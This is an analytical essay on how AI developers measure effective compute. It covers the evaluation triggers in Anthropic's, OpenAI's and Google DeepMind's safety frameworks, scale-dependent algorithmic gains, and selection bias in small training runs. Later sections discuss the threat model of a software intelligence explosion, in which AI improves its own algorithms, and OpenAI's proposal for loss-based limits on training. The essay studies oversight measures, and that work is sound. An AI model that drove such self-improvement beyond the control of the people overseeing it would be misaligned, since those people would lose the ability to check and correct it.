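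The first two factors came from outside estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, and the third was an informal estimate. As far as the policy shows, none came from Anthropic's own small training runs. The factor of 3 for post-training also seems inconsistent with the footnote, which defines effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model. Without that factor, effective compute would grow about 12-fold a year instead of 35-fold, and a fourfold increase would take nearly seven months instead of under five.

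### A doubled pace of progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July and has no effective-compute trigger. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy gives no number for "significantly", whereas the earlier wording, "notably more capable", meant a factor of four.

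Effective compute now appears only indirectly, in the threshold for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, Anthropic would have to observe or expect a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and automation would have to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling. The doubling is relative to both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without a significant contribution from AI.

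In the policy's example of this doubling, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so the "effective scaleup" is 9-fold. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, which makes the yearly factor 9 × 9, or 81. Version 2.2 had squared its 35-fold estimate in the same way and rounded the result to 1,000.

In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic's threshold referred to compressing two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one, which readers could take to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic says version 3.1 clarified that it meant progress in capabilities, which is different because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. In July Anthropic added that a constant or slowing pace would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It conceded that the threshold "has proven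 difficult to operationalize".

The new test is less sensitive to measurement error. An error of a factor of 1.5 could make a fourfold trigger unreliable, but it matters much less when distinguishing 9-fold from 81-fold growth. But the company needs a consistent record over several model generations, and a model could become considerably more dangerous at the normal pace without triggering this clause. The risk reports are supposed to cover that case.

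### OpenAI's twofold interval

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI planned to test its models as often as needed to catch any significant change in capability, including after a major algorithmic breakthrough or whenever effective compute had more than doubled. In the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI was slightly more specific and promised evaluations at every twofold increase "during training runs".

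OpenAI did not define effective compute in this framework or name a baseline or metric for it. The separate clause on algorithmic breakthroughs makes the term's meaning harder to guess. If effective compute already includes better algorithms, a major breakthrough would usually raise it, and the clause would add little. OpenAI may have been thinking of breakthroughs that would not show up in held-out loss, or may simply have wanted a second safeguard.

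OpenAI also used a twofold gain elsewhere in the framework, to illustrate "critical", the highest level of risk from autonomous models. This level included a model able to conduct AI research by itself, such as one that could find and validate a 2x improvement in compute efficiency without human help. Validating such an improvement, which is a compute multiplier of 2, would presumably involve small training runs like those described earlier.

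Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the promise to test at every doubling of effective compute. Testing now depends mainly on deployment. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially extend what AI systems can do (even if only staff use them), and significant changes to how an existing model is deployed. It also covers minor updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. During development, OpenAI will select a checkpoint for testing if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The framework sets no limit on how far training can go between tests.

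The change log lists twelve changes, but not this one. OpenAI gives a possible reason elsewhere in the document, where it says that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities without as much training as before. An interval based on training compute would miss some of those gains. But OpenAI did not connect this to the missing clause.

OpenAI now describes the pace of progress in terms of model generations. A model can reach the "critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Someone would still have to decide what counts as equivalent progress. In a separate document on legal requirements, published in May 2026, OpenAI described the framework as still the foundation of its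 approach (OpenAI, 2026).

### Google DeepMind's sixfold interval and capability index

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The company would use the tests to get early warning if a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round. A critical capability level is a level of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk.

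The company said it would design the tests to leave an adequate safety buffer, but the clause does not specify its size. By the same reasoning as for Anthropic, the buffer would have to be larger than sixfold. Otherwise, a model that narrowly avoided a warning in one round of tests could reach the critical level by the next.

If effective compute grew 35-fold a year, OpenAI's interval would pass in a little over two months, Anthropic's in under five and Google DeepMind's in six, which makes OpenAI's promise look the strictest. But the comparison holds only if the three companies measured the same thing. With different baselines or test sets, one company could measure a fourfold increase where another measured a threefold one.

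By 2026 Google DeepMind was tracking its progress with an internal capability index, a single number that combines a model's results on many tests. Its most detailed statement on the subject was the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published with the model's release in October. The news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

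Six weeks later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, he told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran without people.

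Both statements can be true. AI could be contributing a good deal to each new model while the overall pace stays the same, if further progress is getting harder or some other input is growing more slowly. A capability index can't distinguish these cases, because it rises whether the gain comes from more processors, a better recipe or more post-training. To tell them apart, the company would need each model's physical compute and a multiplier for its recipe. Under Anthropic's July amendment, which deals with the same situation, an index rising at a steady pace would not count as a dramatic acceleration.

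### Amodei on the size of compute multipliers

The best-known figures for individual gains come from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised investors with a capable and apparently cheap model. Amodei explained compute multipliers in terms of money. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of some important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. With a multiplier of 2, a company can reach 40% for $5 million, or 60% for $50 million.

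Amodei wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds many such gains. He put most of them at a factor of about 1.2, some at about 2, and an occasional very large one at about 10. He guessed that their combined effect is a factor of about 4 a year. If the gains multiply, two medium-sized ones or seven to eight small ones would produce that factor.

Amodei compared this guess with an older figure of 1.68 a year from a 2020 paper by Amodei's team. That figure is Hernandez and Brown's result for image recognition, where the compute needed halved every 16 months, converted to a yearly rate. Amodei thought progress had probably sped up a lot since then, and noted that the older figure left out hardware and how efficiently the software used it. The newer guess presumably includes at least some of these, which would make it broader than a multiplier measured in FLOP.

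This makes Amodei's estimate hard to compare with the factor of 2.8 a year for better algorithms in Anthropic's policy of May 2025. Multiplying that by the policy's factor of 3 for post-training would give 8.4 a year, twice Amodei's guess. The figures cover different things, so they don't necessarily conflict, but Amodei did not publish the experiments behind the estimate.

The yearly rate mattered to the essay's argument about DeepSeek. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. At a factor of 4 a year, a model of similar quality should have cost about 2.8 to 4 times less to train. Amodei therefore saw DeepSeek's low costs as roughly in line with the trend. At a factor of 2 a year, the expected reduction would be only 1.7 to 2 times, which would make DeepSeek's achievement more impressive.

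### Was Claude 3.5 Sonnet a fourfold increase?

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, when the first version of its policy was still in force. In an addendum to its model card, the company said Sonnet was more capable than Claude 3 Opus, its strongest earlier model, but fell short of the fourfold increase in effective compute that would have required the full set of evaluations. Anthropic tested Sonnet for dangerous abilities anyway and concluded that its existing safety measures were enough. It did not publish the effective compute of either model.

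Some forum readers found this puzzling and disagreed about what effective compute meant. Some took it as a measure of predicted performance, the compute a baseline model would need to do as well as Sonnet. Others took it as adjusted FLOP, the operations Anthropic had used multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. The two measures agree if both models divide their compute optimally between size and data, but they can differ a lot if one model is overtrained.

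Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula shows how large the difference can be. The three hypothetical models below share the same recipe, so the factor for better algorithms is 1 and adjusted FLOP equals physical compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Physical compute (FLOP) | Removable loss | Compute-optimal FLOP for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, compute-optimal | 41 billion | 4.0 trillion | 1 × 10²⁴ | 0.221 | 1 × 10²⁴ |
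| B, overtrained | 20 billion | 33 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ | 0.195 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| C, compute-optimal | 117 billion | 14 trillion | 1 × 10²⁵ | 0.155 | 1 × 10²⁵ |

If a company follows model A with model B, adjusted FLOP rises fourfold and the company has to run its evaluations. Measured by performance, the increase is only 2.3-fold and it doesn't. If it then follows B with C, the answers are reversed. Adjusted FLOP rises 2.5-fold, but the performance-based figure rises 4.4-fold. Neither reading is always the more cautious one. (Model B has far more text per parameter than the models behind the formula, so the exact numbers are not reliable.)

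In the 2023 wording, the compute needed "to train a model" with older techniques could mean the compute for the same model, with its actual size and data, or for any model that performs as well. The policy's suggestion to track test loss favours the second reading, and the version 2 footnote adopts it explicitly. The second reading also suits a safety rule better, because the danger depends on what a model can do rather than on how much its developer spent. Adjusted FLOP has the practical advantage that a company can estimate it before training starts.

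Even the later footnote doesn't specify whether the compute added to the baseline model goes into more parameters, more text or both. Adding only text would improve the baseline model slowly, so matching a new model would take more compute than if the baseline could also gain parameters. The new model's effective compute would then look larger.

Sonnet's advantage may also have come partly from post-training, which a test of the pretrained model would not capture. Amodei later called Sonnet a mid-sized model, so it may well have been overtrained. But Anthropic has not published Sonnet's parameter count or amount of training text, so forum readers could not work out which reading the company had used, or whether the other reading would have triggered the evaluations.

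### What each developer has disclosed

Loss curves and physical compute figures can provide some of the missing information. OpenAI and Anthropic have released some loss results, and Anthropic has given an upper bound on the compute used for most of its 2026 models. The table compares the companies' policies and Amodei's essay with Microsoft AI's technical report, which describes the measurement in the most detail.

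| Developer | Definition | Yardstick | Baseline | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published in 2023 and made more exact in version 2; absent from version 3.4 | Test loss as an example (2023); a weighted mix of datasets, weights unpublished (2025) | "Baseline model", not named | Fourfold trigger until 2026; 35-fold yearly growth, based partly on outside estimates; Amodei's guess of about 4 a year for multipliers; no effective compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
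| OpenAI | None in either framework | None in either framework | None in either framework | Twofold interval in 2023, absent from version 2 |
| Google DeepMind | The 2024 clause has a footnote on the term | None in the clause itself; an internal capability index by 2026 | None in the clause itself | Sixfold interval in 2024; a steady rise in the index, reported in October 2026 |
| Microsoft AI | Formula for the compute multiplier | Weighted loss on nearly 40 sets of private text, with weights by category | Its latest scaling ladder, with model sizes | Multipliers for individual design changes, such as 1.35 for a larger pool of experts |

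## Whether a gain measured in small runs holds in large ones

Amodei doesn't say what size of training run his figures of 1.2, 2 and 10 for individual gains apply to. The size matters because a recipe that saves half the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP may not save half at 10²⁵ FLOP. Some changes to a recipe save roughly the same share of compute in small and large runs. Others help much more in large runs, and some help only in small ones.

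### The arithmetic of a scale-dependent gain

A scale-dependent gain is an improvement whose compute multiplier changes with the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article, illustrates this with lines on a graph of capability against training compute. A better recipe may shift the line sideways, which saves the same factor of compute at every scale. It may also make the line steeper, so that the saving grows with compute.

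In the earlier worked example, the baseline's loss above E was 0.80·(C/10²⁰)^(−0.10). Suppose a new recipe's loss above E is 0.78·(C/10²⁰)^(−0.11). The same calculation as before gives

M(C) = (0.80/0.78)^10 × (C/10²⁰)^0.10 ≈ 1.29 × (C/10²⁰)^0.10

The last exponent is the ratio of the two slopes minus one, 0.11/0.10 − 1.

| New recipe's compute (FLOP) | Baseline's loss above E | New recipe's loss above E | Multiplier |
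|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.268 | 1.294 | 0.81 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.800 | 0.780 | 1.29 |
| 10²² | 0.505 | 0.470 | 2.04 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.318 | 0.283 | 3.24 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.253 | 0.220 | 4.07 |

A developer who measured the multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOP and applied it to a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would calculate an effective compute of 1.29 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the correct figure is 4.07 × 10²⁵. If the company's previous model had used 10²⁵ FLOP and the baseline recipe, only the correct figure would have met Anthropic's old fourfold trigger. The new recipe is also worse than the baseline below about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a team whose test runs stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have rejected it.

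An effective-compute figure therefore needs a stated reference scale and baseline. Even "at 10²⁵ FLOP" is slightly ambiguous, because it could mean the compute used by the new recipe or by the baseline. If the baseline uses 10²⁵ FLOP, the new recipe can match it with 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the multiplier is 3.6 instead of 4.07.

Developers can't easily measure the slopes precisely enough to know which case they are in. The multiplier at 10²⁵ FLOP would be 2.3 if the new recipe's exponent were 0.105, and 7.2 if the exponent were 0.115. At 10²¹ FLOP, the loss with either exponent would differ from the loss with an exponent of 0.11 by about 0.007, which is smaller than the effect of the random starting point in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

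Techniques differ in how clearly their benefits show in small models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* contrasts layer normalization, which sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still common, with multi-query attention, which saves memory inside a model. Researchers introduced multi-query attention in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models. Memory was not a major constraint for these models, so the benefit was hard to see. The technique became important once models were much larger.

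### How much past progress depended on scale

The 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team mostly at MIT, investigated which inventions produced this gain. The team first ran ablations on a Transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) with only 3.6 million parameters, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

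The individual gains were small. Rotary position encoding, which represents each token's position in the text, gave a multiplier of 1.44 over the original Transformer's method. A newer activation function gave 1.17. Normalizing signals before each block of the network instead of after it gave 1.87, and the AdamW optimizer gave 1.67 over plain gradient descent. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

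Undoing four of the changes at once reduced compute efficiency by a factor of 1.33, well below the 3.55 expected from multiplying their separate effects. The team took the 1.33 from fitted scaling curves, but individual training runs gave 2.7, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. The team suggests an analogy with putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in the Model T, so someone who swapped one part at a time would give each modern part too much credit.

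The modern Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at this tiny scale than the LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. Adding published estimates of the gains from mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenizers raised the total to about 76, which still left a factor of 290 between that total and the 22,000.

The team then trained both architectures at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At these exponents, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The team extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical notable model's compute in 2023, and got the following breakdown.

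| Change | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by the 2020 rules | 352 |
| 2020 rules to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two gains account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both depend on the size of the training run. The gain from the Chinchilla rule does so even though the architecture's scaling slope stays the same. According to the paper's formula, following Kaplan's 2020 advice wastes almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it multiplies the compute needed by about 1.2 at 10²⁰ and by 7 at 10²³. Kaplan's team had worked at scales where the mistake wasted little compute, and the waste became large when other developers followed the advice in much larger runs.

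These totals depend on extending the curves at least five orders of magnitude past the data, since the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic and points out that the strength of the scale dependence could change with scale. The MIT team's own sensitivity test supports this concern. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

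The label "scale-independent" is also open to doubt. The Transformer's exponent was 0.093 with the post-2017 improvements and 0.089 without them, and the team treats these values as practically the same. But by the formula for M(C), that difference would nearly double the multiplier as compute rises from 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP.

The team assumed a constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. The research group Forethought disputes this in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, citing two later studies. One puts the gain at 7 times at 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

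The team also didn't run any experiments on data, which is a large omission. Epoch AI thinks data accounts for much of the progress in training, and notes that models kept improving through a year in which training compute grew little. Gains that depend on scale can't easily explain that improvement.

The qualitative result seems more reliable than the numbers. Transformers improved faster with compute than LSTMs over the range the team tested, and no plausible error in the fit removes the difference. An earlier version of the paper extended the curves to the compute of 2025 and gave a total efficiency gain of 21,400 times. Forethought compares this with the gain from the same inventions at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is only 155 times. At that fixed scale, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7.

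### Gains that shrink

A gain that shrinks as runs get larger is more worrying for a developer deciding what to put in the next model. Most of the evidence on this comes from studies of optimizers, because researchers have compared them often.

Wen and colleagues trained models at four sizes, with one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. The best speedup they found over a well-tuned AdamW fell from 1.4 times for their smallest models, with 130 million parameters, to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion.

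They also fitted scaling curves to 16 runs with AdamW and Muon and extrapolated them to a model with 7 billion parameters. The curves predicted that Muon would finish with a slightly higher loss than AdamW, so its multiplier, 1.4 in the smallest runs, would have fallen below 1. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the Chinchilla amount of text takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, far less than training a frontier model.

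At a fixed model size, the speedups of Muon and two similar optimizers, Soap and Kron, grew with the amount of training text. Muon was best with up to four times the Chinchilla amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Many developers now overtrain their models well beyond that ratio, so small compute-optimal runs could lead them to choose the wrong optimizer even if model size made no difference.

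Batch size can cause the same problem. A parallel study by Semenov and colleagues ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. The most carefully tuned experiments in the parallel study used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches suit experiments on a few processors, but large ones are needed to keep a big cluster busy. A method that does best in a small test on a few processors can therefore do less well in the real run on a large cluster.

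Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, got a much better result for Muon. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, reported that it needed about 52% of the FLOP that AdamW needed for comparable performance, a multiplier of 1.9. At first, they also saw Muon's clear advantage over AdamW in small models shrink as they trained larger models on more text.

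They traced the problem to parameters that kept growing during training. The original version of Muon had no weight decay, which AdamW users normally apply. In a test with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, about five times the compute-optimal amount of text, Muon without weight decay learned faster at first but lost ground later. With weight decay, Muon finished ahead of both AdamW and the original version. They made a second correction because the typical size of Muon's adjustments depends on the shape of each matrix, and matrix shapes change as models grow.

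So a gain that fades with scale may point to a fault in the recipe that someone can fix. Qiu and colleagues' steady 1.4-fold speedup likewise disappeared when they stopped adjusting the settings for model size. The same problem might also explain Wen and colleagues' falling speedups. They predicted the best settings for their 1.2-billion-parameter models from smaller runs, but checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. There, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one found. If the predicted settings for Muon were further from the best ones, its speedup at that size would look too small.

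Wen and colleagues note that Moonshot's scaling experiments covered only the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. Moonshot went on to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters (3 billion active), on 5.7 trillion tokens, using about 10²³ FLOP. Moonlight did well on the MMLU exam compared with other developers' models of similar training compute, but this is weak evidence about the optimizer because those models also differed in data and architecture.

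Developers' choices are further evidence. Moonshot used a variant of Muon for its much larger Kimi K2, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) describes optimizers of this type as beginning to replace AdamW. A company is unlikely to train its flagship model with an optimizer it expects to do worse. But the paper also attributes the switch to more stable training and to settings that carry over better between model sizes, so adoption doesn't show that the multiplier is still 1.9.

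The time a method adds to training can also change with scale. *Dion* (2025), which introduces a rival to Muon, estimates what Muon would add to the training of Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. In theory, the extra arithmetic is 0.5% of the total. But the way developers then divided the work would make many processors repeat the same calculation, adding an estimated 24 seconds to each of about a million steps, or 278 days in total. Better software could remove much of this extra time. A multiplier measured in tokens or theoretical operations would not include any of it.

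Evidence is mixed on whether optimizers change the slope of the curve. The MIT team found no real difference in slope between AdamW and plain gradient descent. But *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) found that loss fell more steeply with Muon than with gradient descent as models of about 100 million parameters trained on more text. Both optimizers used the same batch size, about a million tokens. The MIT team had found it nearly impossible to scale up gradient descent except with very small batches, so the steeper slope may partly reflect a batch size that suited Muon.

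Developers have even less evidence about whether gains in post-training hold in larger runs. In reinforcement learning, PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO, a rival method, does not use a critic. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic or Not to Critic*, compared the two in more than 1,200 training runs. The critic justified its extra compute at small compute budgets, but at large ones GRPO could match PPO with less compute, so a developer relying on the small runs would have chosen the wrong method for a large one.

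Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning as a whole works much better in large models, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce the success. Nobody has published a curve that would convert this effect into a multiplier. By contrast, a data-filtering study that Forethought cites found that removing low-quality text helped at small amounts of compute, but that with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

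### Picking the best of many noisy trials

A gain can also appear to fade because it was partly luck. Developers test many ideas and keep the ones with the best results. Each result is the true effect plus some noise, and the noise is likely to have been favourable for the idea that scored best.

Suppose a team tests 20 changes that have no effect, and chance gives each measured difference in loss a standard deviation of 0.005. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to lower the loss by 1.87 standard deviations, or 0.0093. On the invented baseline curve at 10²¹ FLOP, this gives a multiplier of 1.16. With 100 such changes, the best would get 1.22. Amodei put most of the gains that companies find at about 1.2, so the best of many useless changes could look like a typical discovery.

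Some real ideas do work, so now suppose that their true effects on loss also vary, with an average of zero and the same standard deviation as the noise. The best of 20 will then show an average improvement of 0.0132, half of which will be real. The developer will measure a multiplier of 1.23 when the true one is 1.11. If it repeats this seven times and multiplies the results, it will claim a gain of more than 4 when the true gain is about 2.

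Uneven tuning can introduce the same bias. A developer who tries 50 combinations of settings for the new recipe and five for the baseline also gives the new recipe more chances of a lucky result. Requiring a minimum improvement, such as Wen and colleagues' 0.003, filters out some of the noise, but not noise larger than that minimum.

A developer can avoid this selection bias by measuring the winning change again with new random starting points and ignoring the result that got it selected. Testing the complete new recipe at a larger size also works, as long as the developer reports that test's result instead of the product of the earlier multipliers. The larger test will usually show a smaller gain, so the gain can seem to shrink with scale even if the true multiplier is the same at every scale.

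Selection in small runs also discards good changes. In the table above, the new recipe has a multiplier of 0.81 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so it would rank near the bottom in a search at that scale. The measured gains of the changes that survive are too large, and some of the changes that would have helped the final model most are missing.

### Measuring again every few months

Gains that depend on scale can distort a company's figures, depending on how often the company measures and what it compares. Davidson discussed this in November 2026 as part of a debate about a "software intelligence explosion", a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster while the stock of computing hardware stays about the same.

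In many models of this loop, the outcome depends on a quantity r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort that goes into it. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Estimates of r use data from a period when compute grew quickly.

Davidson illustrates the problem with made-up numbers. Suppose researchers discovered mixture-of-experts models in 2020, when the largest training runs used 10²² FLOP, and the method now gives a fourfold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP. Some of that gain comes from the thousandfold growth in compute after the discovery. There would be no such growth during a software intelligence explosion, so an r calculated from the full fourfold gain would be too high.

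The hypothetical recipes from the start of this section show how much the method of comparison matters. Suppose a company switches from the baseline to the new recipe when its runs use 10²² FLOP. Over the next three years, its compute grows tenfold a year and it finds no further improvements.

| Method | Gain recorded after three years |
|---|---|
| One comparison at a fixed 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.29 |
| Yearly comparisons with the previous year's recipe, multiplied together | 2.04 |
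| One comparison with the original baseline at 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.07 |

The chain of yearly comparisons stays at 2.04 because after the first year the company is comparing the new recipe with itself. Anyone who keeps comparing with the original baseline will see efficiency rise by 26% a year, even though the company has had no new ideas. In a more realistic case from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary Transformers, given the paper's constant factor of 2 for mixture of experts.

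Davidson thinks AI companies' figures are closer to a chain of measurements, in which a company compares its new model with the scaling curve of its previous recipe every few months. Compute grows little between measurements, so its growth can inflate each measured gain only slightly. Davidson concludes that scale-dependent algorithms weaken the case for an intelligence explosion, but probably not by much.

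The central premise is, as Davidson says, a guess based on what would be natural for a company to do and on rumours of efficiency gains of 10 times a year. It has some support, because Microsoft AI tests each change against its latest scaling ladder. But those tests use models smaller than the flagship, and other companies may do something different. The argument that a chain of recent comparisons inflates gains less than one comparison with an old baseline doesn't depend on the guess.

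Davidson also proposes a correction for the inflation that remains. In the earlier example, the 2025 recipe would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, a multiplier of 3.3. The company would instead apply the 2026 recipe with 2025's compute, 10²⁵ FLOP, and find out how much compute the 2025 recipe would need to match this smaller model. If it would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5. The company then has to extend the old recipe's curve only 2.5 times beyond its largest run, instead of 10 times. But it must either do an additional run of 10²⁵ FLOP or estimate the result from smaller ones.

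The drop from 3.3 to 2.5 could be large enough to reverse the prediction. The quantity r uses growth rates, so the relevant comparison is between logarithms, and the logarithm of 2.5 is 24% smaller than that of 3.3. This would turn an r of 1.2 into 0.9. These numbers are illustrative and assume yearly measurements. If the same gains arrived evenly through the year and the company measured every quarter, the correction to the growth rate would be only about 6%, which fits Davidson's conclusion much better.

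However, quarterly measurement makes the correction smaller partly because it counts gains differently. It counts a change that the company discovers in the autumn at its value for the autumn's level of compute, which is higher than January's. Davidson's correction removes the growth in compute after a discovery but keeps the growth before it.

That earlier growth may matter a lot. Forethought suggests that larger training runs make new improvements discoverable, because a multiplier of 1.05 in last year's experiments is hard to distinguish from noise and one of 1.5 is not. If so, a company whose compute stopped growing might find fewer new ideas, and its past record would be a poor guide to its future progress even after the correction. Forethought adds that the company could instead find more new ideas if an intelligence explosion began at a much larger scale than today's, where researchers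 had not yet looked for improvements. Neither effect shows up in a company's chain of multipliers, because those measurements all come from years when compute was growing.

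## What held-out loss leaves out

Under most of these multipliers, two models with the same held-out loss count as equally good. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that let outsiders test this assumption on the companies' own models. The companies were debating safety limits, but the figures are also relevant to effective compute.

### OpenAI's case for loss as a shared measure

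In a 22 November essay, Pachocki argued that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform common safety standards. The argument starts from the equivalence of prediction and compression. A model that gives the next token a probability p can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so the better it predicts a text, the less space the text needs. A loss of 0.904 comes to 1.30 bits per token. Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities emerge mainly through progress in compression, however much of the development work AI does.

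OpenAI has privately tracked its models' loss since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, the test text has been code from OpenAI's own codebase, which is easier to keep out of training than public text. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1, where a perplexity of 2 is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens.

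Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also expects today's methods of auditing models to work less well at that level. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the resulting proposal. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross the first until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

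A company with a better recipe can build a stronger model without using more FLOP, which gives a limit on loss one clear advantage over a limit on physical compute. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, quotes a researcher known as Tenobrus who prefers loss for this reason. Loss has also remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

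Developers cannot predict from held-out loss which abilities a model will have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore a guess, based on past experience, that something important will happen.

### A change of pace in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's range in about five or six months at the newer pace, compared with around three years at the older one.

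METR treats the break as unexplained. It left an unreleased internal model out of the fit, offered several hypotheses, and discussed what additional data would help. This caution is warranted because the fit estimates four numbers (two slopes, the date of the break and the height of the line) from only 12 models. The chart also dates models by their release or evaluation rather than their training. If OpenAI released its latest models two months sooner after training than its earlier ones, the loss would seem to fall faster than it did.

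Loss also fell less evenly than the earlier line suggests. The post on Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. Most of the fall before 2026 therefore came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4.5, a much larger model from early 2025, had a lower loss, which OpenAI did not reach again until GPT-5.5.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied those two years of ordinary human research and used computing power that it had built up in the meantime. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and says METR should have included it.

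If gw is right, neither of METR's two slopes is a good predictor of the future pace. The average decline from 0.99 in 2022 to about 0.76 some four years later is roughly 0.06 a year, and the pace should fall back towards that figure once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Another year at 0.156 would be strong evidence against the catching-up explanation.

The break could also be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested, and OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small. Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code would exaggerate their general progress.

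### Equal loss, unequal scores

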